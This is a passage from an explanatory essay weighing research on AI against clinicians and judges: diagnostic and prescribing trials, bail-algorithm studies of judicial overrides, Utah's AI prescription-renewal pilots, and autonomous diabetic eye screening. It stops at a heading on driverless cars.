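The laboratory results were mixed. The AI's comments led workers to drop 30 malaria tests that would have been negative, which saved money. They also led workers to add 27 anaemia tests, of which one (about 4%) was positive, compared with 11% when the researchers tested adults with symptoms suggesting anaemia. In one case, the AI advised a worker to make sure a malaria test was positive before starting treatment. The worker deleted the test and kept the drug, and the patient did have malaria.

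None of the standards of comparison is perfect, including the on-site physicians, who ordered no test for nearly all of the patients who turned out to have anaemia. The study also assessed plans rather than whether patients recovered, since no patient received treatment based on the AI's advice.

It does, however, provide unusually direct evidence about human review. The AI made 3.8 suggestions per patient. About 53% would have brought the plan closer to the physician's, and 35% would have moved it further away. Based on the averages Abaluck and colleagues report, the workers followed 37% of the suggestions that brought the plan closer and 34% of those that moved it away, so they were hardly filtering the advice. But removing the workers would not have fixed the advice. Even when the researchers gave the AI the physician's own description of the patient's symptoms, it made more than one suggestion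 per patient that led away from the physician's plan.

### A warning that reduced deaths

AI assistance can reduce deaths among hospital patients. The review *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* describes a randomised trial with 15,965 hospital patients and 39 physicians. An AI analysed each patient's electrocardiogram, a tracing of the heart's electrical activity, and alerted the physician if it classified the patient as at high risk of dying. Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the AI group had died, compared with 4.3% of the others. The reduction was mainly among patients the AI had classified as high risk.

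Two differences from Penda may explain the clearer result. First, this trial was larger, and deaths among its patients were about twice as common as treatment failures at Penda, so a moderate benefit was easier to detect. Second, the AI probably gave physicians information they could not see in the tracing, whereas the AI tools at Penda and in Kano mostly commented on facts the clinician had just typed.

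### When patients talk to the AI

In all of these studies, a clinician collected the facts. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) gave that job to Google's AMIE, which earlier studies had tested with actors. One hundred patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center described their problem to AMIE by text chat up to five days before an urgent care appointment. AMIE gave them a list of possible diagnoses to discuss, and the clinic sent the conversation to the clinician who would see them.

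A physician watched each conversation live and could stop it if the patient was distressed or at risk of harm, but never had to. In three cases the physician added or corrected something, such as the date of an operation that AMIE had placed in the future. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports as many as six such cases. Having no stops in 100 conversations is encouraging, but the true rate of stops could still be as high as about 3%, which would be many patients in a busy clinic. Staff had also screened out emergencies beforehand, and the study excluded pregnant patients, mental health problems and anyone without a computer.

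AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the eventual diagnosis for 90% of the 98 patients who kept their appointments, and ranked it first for 56%. These figures may slightly overstate AMIE's accuracy, because the final diagnosis for 52 of the patients was based on clinical judgment without a confirming test, and many of the clinicians had read AMIE's list before the visit.

Brodeur and colleagues also had physicians compare AMIE's treatment plans with the clinicians' plans without knowing which was which. Their ratings did not differ significantly for appropriateness or safety, but they considered the clinicians' plans more practical and better value for money. AMIE had no findings from a physical examination, whereas the clinicians had those and, in most cases, AMIE's notes. Neither the patients nor the clinicians saw AMIE's plans, so the study tested how AMIE takes histories under close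 supervision and did not test it in treating patients.

The Oxford experiment that Wachter cited, by Andrew Bean and colleagues, shows what can go wrong when nobody supervises people's conversations with an LLM. About 1,300 British adults read a description of an illness and had to decide what might be wrong and where to seek help. When the researchers gave the descriptions directly to three LLMs from 2024, the models named a relevant condition about 95% of the time. People who chatted with the same models named one less than 35% of the time, and did no better than people who used whatever they would normally use at home. Many left out important details or failed to pick the right answer from the possibilities the model offered.

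The participants were relaying somebody else's symptoms, as Emanuel and Baker-Butler objected, and they also had to work out for themselves what to tell the model. AMIE leads the conversation and checks its understanding before offering a diagnosis, which probably helps. In *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026), Google offered 5,960 American adults either an ordinary chatbot or one of two versions that guide people through preparing for an appointment. Clinicians rated the guided conversations as more comprehensive and better suited to the person, and about equally safe. But the researchers compared chatbots with one another, and measured how prepared people felt rather than whether their care improved.

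### Treatment without a clinician's approval

In an older and much smaller trial, an AI did change patients' treatment by itself. People with type 2 diabetes who start insulin need frequent dose changes, but usually get them only at appointments months apart. *Use of Voice-Based Conversational Artificial Intelligence for Basal Insulin Prescription Management* (Nayak, Vakili and colleagues, 2023) tested a smart speaker that asked 16 patients each day about their blood sugar and told them how much insulin to take. Another 16 patients received their usual care and kept a log.

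The patients with the speaker took a median of 15 days to reach the right dose. Most of the others had not reached it when the trial ended after 56 days. By then, 81% of the speaker group had their blood sugar under control, compared with 25% of the usual-care group. Mild episodes of low blood sugar were about equally common (11 in the speaker group and 10 in the usual-care group), and nobody had a severe one. Blood sugar is an indirect measure of outcomes like blindness or a heart attack, but it is much more closely tied to them than a reviewer's opinion of the notes.

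No clinician approved the individual doses, so the AI made those decisions alone, but its autonomy was limited. Each patient's clinician had chosen the starting dose, the target and the rules for changing the dose, and the software applied those rules mechanically. Nayak and colleagues say they did not design the system to let the AI decide independently.

The software did better because it was more available, not because it had better judgment. It changed each patient's dose about seven times in eight weeks, while clinicians made fewer than two changes. A nurse who phoned every morning and followed the same rules might have done just as well, but few clinics could afford one.

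*Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare* describes a larger trial, in which Mathioudakis and colleagues (2025) assigned 368 American adults at risk of diabetes to an AI-led lifestyle programme or to human coaches, who were not licensed professionals. After a year, 31.7% of the AI group and 31.9% of the coached group had met the combined goals for weight, exercise and blood sugar. *AI-Driven Lifestyle Interventions for Reducing Diabetes Risk* reports that 64% completed the AI programme, compared with 50% for the coached one. This is good evidence that AI can substitute for human coaches, but bad advice about exercise rarely does the kind of harm that a wrong dose of insulin can.

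No trial so far appears to have randomised patients between a physician and an LLM that diagnoses and treats them on its own. *Directional AI Advice* (July 2026) reports an experiment covering thousands of visits in which some patients had access to a chatbot and others did not, but all of them saw a physician. In breast screening, where randomised trials are most advanced, *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* concludes that AI reduces radiologists' workload without finding fewer cancers, but that as of the end of 2025 nobody had produced the evidence needed to replace them. Some systems already act without a clinician's approval, including Utah's prescribing pilots and automated retinal screening, but these are not randomised comparisons with physicians.

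| Study | Who made the final decision | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Korom and colleagues, Kenya | Clinical officer | Assistance |
| Agweyu and colleagues, Kenya | Clinical officer | Assistance |
| Abaluck and colleagues, Nigeria | Physician, without the AI | Assistance, on paper only |
| Electrocardiogram warnings | Physician | Assistance |
| Brodeur and colleagues, AMIE | Clinician | Assistance with history-taking |
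| Bean and colleagues | Layperson, in an imagined illness | Assistance to the public |
| Nayak and colleagues, insulin | AI, within rules a clinician chose | Substitution for dose changes |
| Mathioudakis and colleagues, diabetes prevention | AI and the participant | Substitution for lifestyle coaches |

Even the two substitution trials lack the comparison needed to test Emanuel and colleagues' thesis. They compared AI with people working without it but had no third group in which a professional reviewed each of the AI's decisions, so they can't show whether that review would have made patients better or worse off.

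## Comparisons with decisions that judges and doctors have already made

Courts and hospitals hold records of millions of past decisions, so researchers can make some comparisons without running a new experiment. They train an algorithm on part of the records, using only facts available at the time of each decision, and then check what it would have decided in the remaining cases. This method puts nobody at risk and, unlike tests on written cases, uses decisions that had real consequences. But the records show only what happened after the decision the judge or doctor made, not what would have happened after a different one.

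Bail is the best-studied example. After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail, based largely on a prediction of what the defendant would do if released. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, trained a machine-learning model to make this prediction and simulated releasing the defendants with the lowest predicted risk. In the simulations, crime fell by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or the number in jail fell by up to 41.9% with the same amount of crime. Violent crime also fell, and racial disparities shrank.

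*Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data* (Rambachan and Ludwig, 2024) explains that New York City's judges base release on whether a defendant would fail to appear in court. The "crime" in the headline figure is therefore largely missed court dates.

### The outcomes nobody saw

Suppose the algorithm would release 100 defendants whom judges detained, and detain 100 whom judges released. Of the 100 whom the judges released, 50 failed, meaning that they missed court or were arrested again. There is no record of how many of the detained defendants would have failed if released, but the algorithm predicts 20%, based on released defendants with similar files. If that is right, the algorithm's choices would lead to 20 failures instead of 50.

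But the judges may have detained these people because of something missing from the data, such as a remark in court about leaving the state. If 60% of them would have failed, the swap replaces 50 failures with 60. The records can't rule out either case, because an outcome (the "label") exists only for people who were treated one way. Researchers call this the selective-labels problem.

Differences between judges can narrow the range. Many courts assign cases almost at random, so a strict judge and a lenient judge see similar defendants. Suppose each sees 1,000 defendants to whom the algorithm gives low risk scores:

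| | Strict judge | Lenient judge |
|---|---|---|
| Released | 900 | 980 |
| Released and failed | 171 | 196 |
| Detained | 100 | 20 |

If the lenient judge had released everyone, between 196 and 216 defendants would have failed, depending on how many of the 20 detained defendants failed. The strict judge's defendants were similar, so releasing all of them would have led to the same range of failures. She released 900 of them, and 171 failed, so between 25 and 45 of the 100 she detained would have failed.

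That is above the predicted 20%, so the strict judge noticed something that the algorithm missed. But it is below 50%, so swapping these 100 people for the ones who failed at 50% would prevent between 5 and 25 failures. With only 1,000 cases per judge, chance could easily move these limits by 35 in either direction, so real studies need far more cases.

Kleinberg and colleagues checked their simulation using the near-random assignment of cases to judges, and concluded that large gains remained. In later, more cautious work on New York City, Ashesh Rambachan estimated in 2024 that at least 20% of the city's judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct from defendants' characteristics, according to Courthouse News.

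### What judges do with a veto

The New York simulation compared an algorithm with judges who decided without it. Emanuel and colleagues' claim is about professionals who can overrule an AI, and bail decisions provide unusually direct evidence on that question too. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied a large mid-Atlantic city where judges see a risk score and a recommendation but may override the recommendation. The decisions date from October 2016 to March 2020, according to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*.

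A judge might override the score because she disagrees with its prediction or because she wants to release more people. To separate these motives, Angelova and colleagues compared the misconduct rate under each judge's decisions with the rate the algorithm would have achieved while releasing the same share of defendants. If a judge differs from the algorithm only in being more lenient, the two rates will be the same.

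The researchers also needed the missing outcomes for this comparison, and they estimated them by extending the pattern across judges. Suppose that among defendants with low scores, judges who release 80% see 16% of them fail, and judges who release 90% see 17% fail. Extending a straight line through those points gives an estimate of 18% failing if judges released all of these defendants.

On average, the overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%, without increasing the number of people released. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% would have done better by flipping a coin. The results were similar when the researchers changed how they extended the pattern.

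This is probably the best field evidence for the general claim that professionals make decisions worse when they overrule a better algorithm. The algorithm was an ordinary risk score, not a sophisticated model. But the other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm, which is hard to reconcile with a rule that professionals should never overrule a superior system.

The successful judges overrode the score about as often as the others, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. But they seem to have made better use of facts the algorithm didn't have, like the broken leg in Meehl's example. In a survey, they put more weight on mental health, drug use and financial resources, while the less successful judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race. The less successful judges also overreacted after a hearing about someone arrested for a serious violent offence while on release.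 They detained more low-risk defendants in other cases, without any detectable improvement in misconduct rates.

A court that wanted to keep only the useful overrides would have trouble choosing in advance which judges to let override. The successful judges were similar to the others in demographics, politics and years of experience, although they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. It would have to track how each judge's overrides turned out, and few judges override often enough for a quick answer.

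### The Dane County experiment

Dane County, Wisconsin, ran a randomised trial of a risk score called the Public Safety Assessment. For two and a half years, ending in December 2019, the county provided the score at half of eligible first hearings (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019, *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*). The score is simple arithmetic on nine facts about a defendant's age and criminal record. Another formula turns it into a recommendation to release the defendant on a signature or to require cash bail. The court commissioners who make these decisions don't have to follow the recommendation, according to the Dane County Community Justice Council's *2024 Year in Review*.

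Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 first-arrest cases from the trial, about 40% of the total. They compared the judge (their term for the commissioner), the judge with the score, and the score alone. Only the first two arrangements were randomised, because the score never decided a case by itself. In the 943 cases where the judge did not see the score, the decisions compare as follows:

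| | Score recommended release | Score recommended cash bail |
|---|---|---|
| Judge released on a signature | 510 | 195 |
| Judge required cash bail | 89 | 149 |

In the 195 cases where the score was harsher than the judge, the judge released the defendant, so the records show whether an arrest followed. In the 89 cases where the score was more lenient, the judge imposed cash bail, so nobody knows what would have happened without it. Ben-Michael and colleagues therefore calculated the best and worst results that using the score alone could have produced. The range was narrow enough to be useful, partly because the score was harsher in most of the disagreements.

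Seeing the score brought the judge's decisions about 6 points closer to its recommendations but did not significantly improve those decisions. Following the score alone would have led to unnecessary cash bail more often than the judge's decisions did, without clearly identifying more of the people who were later arrested again. Whether the judge did better depends on how bad one mistake is compared with the other. The judge was clearly preferable if requiring cash bail unnecessarily is at least 1.78 times as bad as releasing someone who is then arrested. The evidence was ambiguous at lower ratios, and the score was not clearly preferable at any ratio between 0.01 and 100.

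This result doesn't necessarily contradict the study of overrides, in which Angelova and colleagues made the algorithm release as many people as the judges did. In Dane County, the score recommended cash bail in 36% of cases and the judge required it in 25%, so the score could have ranked defendants by risk better than the judge and still recommended more unnecessary bail. In an earlier version of the paper, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) also found that the score alone made significantly more errors about violent crime. But only 5% of the defendants were arrested for a new violent crime, so any rule that requires bail from 36% of defendants will be wrong about most of the people it selects. The county could have raised the score's threshold until it recommended bail in 25% of cases, but the published results don't show whether the score would then have done better than the judge.

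The researchers also gave the same nine facts to Llama 3, an LLM that Meta released in 2024, and it too required unnecessary cash bail more often than the judge did. This is weak evidence about how well an LLM could do with the police report and a transcript of the hearing, and much better models have been released since.

*Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in judicial decisions, concluded that AI tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. The economist Alex Albright found a larger effect in Kentucky, where lenient recommendations from an algorithm increased lenient bail decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases. One explanation is that judges worry less about being blamed for a release that the algorithm recommended. If so, a recommendation can change decisions without giving the judge new information about the defendant.

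### Who gets tested for a heart attack

Emergency doctors face a similar problem when they decide which patients to test for a blocked heart artery. Obermeyer and Mullainathan say in *Diagnosing Physician Error with Machine Learning* that up to 90% of these tests are wasted, yet missed heart attacks are a leading cause of malpractice claims.

Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2022), in *Diagnosing Physician Error*, built a model to predict each patient's risk of a heart attack and compared its predictions with doctors' decisions about whom to test. Doctors tested many patients with low predicted risk, who did not benefit, and left high-risk patients untested. Neither payment for each test nor pressure to save money easily explains both errors. Mullainathan and Obermeyer concluded that doctors were misjudging who was at risk. The doctors seemed to think about risk too simply and to give too much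 weight to obvious signs such as chest pain.

The selective-labels problem also arises here because an untested patient has no test result. A doctor may also have skipped the test for a good reason that the chart doesn't mention. Comparing hospital shifts provides a check, much as comparing strict and lenient judges does in bail cases. Doctors test more patients on some shifts than on others, and patients don't choose their shift. If doctors were right to leave the model's high-risk patients untested, such patients should do no better when they arrive during a shift with more testing. They did do better, which supports the model.

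This is strong evidence that an algorithm could allocate tests better than doctors did, but not that it could replace them, because the replay covers only the decision whether to test patients whom staff had already questioned and examined. The replay also doesn't show what doctors would do with the model's advice.

### Virtual urgent care

Emanuel and Baker-Butler's example of AI doing better on real patients is a study that looked back at 461 video appointments. Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations*, studied a clinic that Cedars-Sinai, a Los Angeles hospital system, runs with the company K Health. In June and July 2024, patients there answered about 25 questions from an AI, which also read their medical records. The AI then suggested a diagnosis, prescriptions, tests and referrals. A physician saw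 the patient by video and made the decision.

Physicians who later graded both sets of recommendations rated the AI's as optimal in 77.1% of visits and the treating physicians' in 67.1%. They rated the AI's as potentially harmful in 2.8% of visits and the treating physicians' in 4.6%, a difference that could be due to chance. They judged the AI's recommendations better in 20.8% of visits, the treating physicians' better in 11.3%, and the two equal in the rest.

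Visits for urinary symptoms were a fifth of the total but, by the reported rates, accounted for nearly two thirds of the AI's net advantage. A typical mistake by physicians was to treat a recurrent infection without ordering a urine test. About two thirds of visits were for respiratory symptoms, and the AI did better in 15.9% of these and the physician in 11.7%.

Those results leave out the cases that were hardest for the AI. Of 639 visits with complete records, it gave no full recommendation in 133, or 21%, because it could not tell with confidence whether the patient needed an emergency department. The physician Arman Shahriar points out in *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine* that this happened even though the researchers had limited the study to simple complaints. The comparison is fair in this respect, since the graders judged the AI and the physicians on the same 461 visits.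 But it supports at most the use of an AI that handles a few common symptoms and escalates about a fifth of its cases.

The grading is a bigger concern. The graders knew which recommendations came from the AI, K Health funded the study, and its employees took part in the grading. In 114 of the 199 visits where the AI and the physician differed, the first two graders disagreed so much that a third had to join them. Shahriar asks whether the AI or the physicians gained from those discussions, but the paper doesn't report this. Bias would have had to change the result in about 46 of the 199 visits to create the whole ten-point gap, which is a lot but not impossible given how often the graders disagreed.

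The study also doesn't show that physicians rejected good advice, because they had to scroll down to see the AI's recommendations, and Zeltzer and colleagues don't know how often physicians did so. Some of the 67.1% may therefore reflect decisions made without seeing the AI's advice. The AI combined older machine-learning methods, trained on past telehealth visits, with hand-written rules, whereas the *JAMA* article is mainly about generative AI. The result is therefore little guide to what an LLM would do in the same clinic.

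The physicians did best when new information came up during the call. Some patients contradicted what they had told the AI about being short of breath, and others had an eye or mouth condition that the physician could see on video. The AI made its recommendation before the appointment began. One that talked to the patient throughout and could process video might catch some of this information.

### Biased records and missing goals

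A replay can't be more reliable than its outcome data, and arrests are an imperfect record of crime. Suppose 20% of released defendants in each of two neighbourhoods commit an offence, but the police catch half of the offenders in one and a quarter in the other. The records will show rates of 10% and 5%, and an algorithm trained on them will treat the first neighbourhood as twice as dangerous. The replay won't detect the mistake, because it scores the algorithm against the same arrests. A judge who sensibly allows for heavy policing may even score worse. Leaving race out of the data doesn't solve this, since a criminal record also reflects where the police have looked for crime.

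Researchers usually respond to concerns about biased arrests by checking outcomes that depend less on the police, such as missed hearings, which courts record themselves. Angelova and colleagues found much the same result whether they counted only missed hearings, only new arrests or only arrests for violence. Biased arrests are therefore unlikely to explain the judges' poor overrides, though the finding doesn't show that the algorithm treats every group fairly.

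Medical records raise a similar problem. Obermeyer and Mullainathan ask whether a heart attack should be defined by a raised level of troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases, or by a particular pattern on an electrocardiogram. An algorithm trained to predict one of these could miss patients whose heart attacks show up only in the other.

Judges may also pursue goals that the algorithm ignores. A judge who cares mainly about violence might accept more missed hearings in exchange for fewer assaults, and would then look worse at predicting than she is. Kleinberg and colleagues reply that their simulated rule could reduce every category of crime and racial disparities at once, so a judge with any mixture of those aims should prefer it. Angelova and colleagues argue that the law tells bail judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, so pursuing other goals would be an error.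 This legal argument is weaker outside bail, because sentencing and much of medicine have several legitimate goals.

Both answers still treat the decision as a prediction of what a person would do if released. Ben-Michael and colleagues acknowledge that the right decision may also depend on what the person would do under the alternative. Their scoring counts someone who would be arrested again with or without cash bail as a correct detection, even though the bail does not prevent the arrest. The best choice is also sometimes an option that the replay leaves out. The successful judges in the override study more often ordered drug treatment or mental-health counselling as a condition of release, an option that a score limited to release or detention does not include.

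## Systems that already decide with little human review

Systems already in use can show what happens once an AI's decisions take effect, which a replay of old records can't, as long as someone records the results. Utah's prescribing pilots, automated screening for diabetic eye disease and driverless cars have all moved towards working without a professional's approval, but to very different degrees. In Utah, physicians were still approving every renewal when the state published its latest results. The eye-screening software has given patients results on its own since 2018, and driverless cars carry passengers with nobody at the wheel.

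### Prescription renewals in Utah

In January 2026, the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) described an AI made by Doctronic, a telehealth company, as the first "to legally prescribe routine refills". According to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), state and federal law would normally forbid this, but Utah waived its requirements and the federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA) signalled that it did not plan to intervene. The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which both sides signed in October 2025 even though it is titled a draft.

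The list of about 190 drugs includes lisinopril, so the woman whose tablets run out on Friday could use the service if she lived in Utah. She would prove her identity online and photograph her pill bottle. The AI would check a national record of dispensed prescriptions for a newer one, then ask her about side effects, other drugs, allergies, recent illnesses and laboratory tests. If her answers fitted its guidelines, it would recommend a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days. It is not allowed to start a drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. It has to pass complicated or contradictory cases to a physician, and she or her pharmacist can ask for a physician at any time.

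The agreement loosens oversight in three phases. For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews each renewal before the pharmacy receives it. For the next 1,000, a physician reviews every decision afterwards. Physicians then review 5% to 10% of renewals each month. The state later made the first phase stricter. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medications now needs 250 prescriptions of its own, and the office's approval, before it can leave that phase.

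Doctronic was still in phase one after seven months, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. Utah's more recent FAQ gives the rules for moving past phase one but doesn't list any group of drugs that has done so. The published results therefore come from a professional working with AI and contain no evidence about the AI working alone.

### What 91% agreement means

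In May, the state released figures for the pilot's first five months. The AI recommended renewal for 72% of requests and escalated the other 28%. The reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, they wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, for the other 9%. They thought 69% of the escalations were appropriate and 31% were too cautious.

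A second physician then reviewed the renewals that the first had questioned. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two considered the renewal appropriate. This second review could only raise the AI's score, because nobody rechecked the renewals that the first physician had approved, and a second physician might have objected to some of those.

All these physicians worked for Doctronic, although the state has since started an independent review. Fierce Healthcare also calls the sample small. If the sample was about 250 requests, as originally planned for phase one, the 3% of renewals that neither physician accepted would be about five cases. The true rate could then be from about 1% to 6%.

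But even a large sample with independent reviewers could not show that the AI is better than physicians, because this measure counts every disagreement against the AI. Suppose the physicians make the right decision on 92 of 100 recommended renewals. They approve 91 and question 9, which leaves two extreme possibilities:

| Where the physicians' 8 errors are | Renewals that were really right | The AI compared with the physicians |
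|---|---|---|
| All among the 9 they questioned | 99 of 100 | Better, 99% against 92% |
| All among the 91 they approved | 83 of 100 | Worse, 83% against 92% |

The agreement rate is 91% in both rows. An AI that copied every mistake the physicians made would score 100%, while one that never made a mistake would score only 92%. High agreement is reassuring if physicians are very accurate at renewals, but nobody has measured how accurate they are.

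The physicians also judged each renewal from the information the AI had gathered. If the woman on lisinopril has been vomiting for three days and the AI doesn't ask about it, the reviewer sees no problem in the file and agrees. The figures could therefore look excellent even if the AI were bad at gathering the relevant information.

One solution is to have independent experts judge the cases where the AI and the clinician disagree. Doctronic's founders helped write a study of 500 urgent-care visits, which the company cites in its application to the state. The AI's first diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of the visits, and expert reviewers judged the AI superior in 36.1% of the rest. This is at least the right kind of comparison, though it covers diagnosis rather than renewals. It would be better still to track which patients ended up in hospital.

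The agreement's benchmarks don't include clinical outcomes, though an annual review is supposed to cover them. Phase one tracks how often the AI approves a request, how often physicians agree, and whether the prescription reaches the pharmacy. Phase two adds how often patients and pharmacists ask for a human, and phase three adds customer satisfaction and speed.

About three months into the Doctronic agreement, Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported no serious safety incidents. Its status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, rates the disagreements between the AI and physicians as posing at most "minor-to-moderate risk". Outside testers found ways to attack the system, but the office thought these attacks were unlikely to harm ordinary users. It acknowledged that it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

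Doctronic may also change the system behind these figures. Its co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals, since physicians found nearly a third of escalations too cautious. Those overly cautious escalations make up about 9 of every 100 requests, so tuning could help many patients. But a less cautious AI will also approve some requests that it used to escalate correctly, and the agreement rate measured before the change won't show how many. TechTarget reports that Michelle Mello, the Stanford scholar who worried about doctors being left with the blame, has warned about vendors changing a tool after a health system has accepted it.

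### The licensing board's objection

In April, the state's medical licensing board complained in a letter that it had learned of the agreement only after the fact (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). Eleven of its 14 members signed the letter, which asked for an immediate suspension. The state refused the next day. It replied that the pilot was safe because a physician reviewed every renewal (Utah Division of Professional Licensing, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation*, 2026). That was a good reason not to stop phase one, but it does not justify phases two and three, which remove that review. The board and the state have since set up a joint working group.

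The American College of Physicians (2026) made the more precise objection in June, arguing that agreement rates "do not, standing alone, establish" that the tool is safe for independent use. It urged the board to oppose any move to autonomy until there was independent evidence on whether the AI misses important problems or wrongly approves or denies renewals. It also treated the physicians' requests for more information as a sign that physicians are still needed, but that inference is weaker because the second physician disagreed with most of those requests.

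Critics had also pointed out that the AI usually doesn't see the patient's medical record. A record of dispensed drugs shows that the woman collected her lisinopril, but not that her kidneys have got worse. In the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), officials agreed that this matters most for chronic disease, which is what the pilot covers. But they recommended that Doctronic encourage, not require, patients to share their records or have a free video appointment. A requirement would shut out many people without a regular doctor, who make up 22% of Utah adults by one estimate.

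Part of their defence was that clinicians often give ordinary renewals little attention too. A clinician covering for a colleague may approve a queue of requests without looking closely at recent tests, and Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency 30-day refill without reaching the prescriber. Comparing the AI with these practices is fairer than comparing it with an ideal physician who reads the whole chart. According to the memo, however, precise national data on how carefully clinicians review renewals are limited. The state is therefore comparing the AI with a human process without knowing the error rate of either.

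The other part was that the drug list excludes anything needing routine laboratory monitoring. That claim is hard to accept, because the list includes metformin, a common diabetes drug, and lisinopril, a blood-pressure drug that leaves the body through the kidneys. The same memo names a kidney test as relevant to metformin and to blood-pressure drugs that leave the body this way. The officials did ask for more protection with some riskier drugs. They wanted patients on certain blood thinners to answer questions about bleeding before each refill and to have current laboratory results on file. They also proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, and the state has since done so.

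### New prescriptions for acne

In October 2026 Utah went further and let an AI start a treatment. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that Nolla Health's system can diagnose acne and prescribe for it, at prices from $4.99 a month. The system may choose only from low-risk creams and gels, and it must block or escalate anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who has severe acne.

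| Oversight | Doctronic, renewals | Nolla, new acne prescriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of every case | First 250 prescriptions in each drug group | Two physicians approve each prescription |
| Review after the fact | Every decision for the next 1,000 patients | Weekly review |
| Review of a sample | 5–10% a month | At least 10% a month |

To leave its first stage, Nolla's AI must reach at least 95% agreement with physicians over hundreds of cases and never miss a "hard stop", such as a pregnancy. The second condition is more useful because an auditor can check whether the AI blocked a pregnant patient, whereas agreement is evidence of good decisions only if the physicians are right. A severe injury would suspend the AI's autonomy, and physicians would again have to approve every case.

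Other companies have joined the programme. Legion Health's pilot covers renewals of psychiatric maintenance drugs, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, and August AI also has a renewal pilot. Expect Fitness may assess patients and give them physiotherapy exercises. Bruce reports in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (2026) that two of the state's large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have signed on. The state is sensibly starting with tasks where mistakes usually do little harm, but success with a task like prescribing acne cream will be weak evidence about riskier ones like treating chest pain.

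### Screening for diabetic eye disease

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, long before the patient notices anything. Treatment prevents much of the resulting blindness, so guidelines recommend regular eye examinations, which many people with diabetes skip. In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, to detect this damage without a clinician interpreting the images. A staff member at an ordinary clinic photographs both eyes. Within minutes, the software either refers the patient to an eye specialist or advises another test in a year.

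Abràmoff and colleagues (2018) describe the trial behind that decision in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*. They enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. A specialist reading centre graded a more thorough set of photographs and scans of the same eyes. Against those grades, the software caught 87.2% of patients with more than mild disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of the others. Both results beat the researchers' preset targets of 85% and 82.5%. Abràmoff founded the company that makes the software.

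The trial had no group of doctors doing the same task, so it showed that the software met a standard but not that it beat a professional. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Ruamviboonsuk et al., 2022) provides a more direct comparison, using Google's system in Thailand's national screening programme. Among more than 7,600 patients, the AI caught 91.4% of those with sight-threatening disease, while retina specialists who read the images caught 84.8%. The two raised false alarms about equally often. This is better evidence than any agreement rate, because a separate panel of specialists determined who had the disease.

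The way the American system divides the work also limits the harm from its errors. Suppose 1,000 people have the test and 100 of them have the disease. At the accuracy found in the 2018 trial, the results would be roughly these:

| AI's result | Has the disease | Does not | Who looks next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refer | 87 | 84 | An eye specialist |
| Test again in a year | 13 | 816 | Nobody until the next test |

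Nearly half of the referrals are false alarms, but a specialist examines every referred patient before treatment. The AI decides alone only when it clears someone. About 1.6% of the people it clears have the disease. Because the damage usually develops slowly, next year's test may still catch it in time, whereas someone wrongly cleared after reporting chest pain can't safely wait for a later test.

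The best evidence of benefit concerns access. *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* (Wolf et al., 2024) describes a trial of 164 patients aged 8 to 21, who were randomly assigned either to have the AI test during a diabetes appointment or to be referred for an eye examination elsewhere. Within six months, everyone in the AI group had completed an examination, compared with 22% of the referral group. Much of this benefit came from having the camera in the room, so a clinic that sent its photographs to a human reader could probably have achieved a similar completion rate, though without an immediate answer. Of the patients the AI flagged, 36% did not see an eye specialist within the six months.

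Despite these results, clinics adopted the technology slowly. *Characterizing the Clinical Adoption of Medical AI Devices through U.S. Insurance Claims* (Wu et al., 2023) found only about 15,000 claims for this kind of test between 2018 and mid-2023 in a large US insurance database, though tens of millions of Americans have diabetes. The software had regulatory approval and good evidence for the whole period, so neither is enough to make an AI common.

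### Driverless cars

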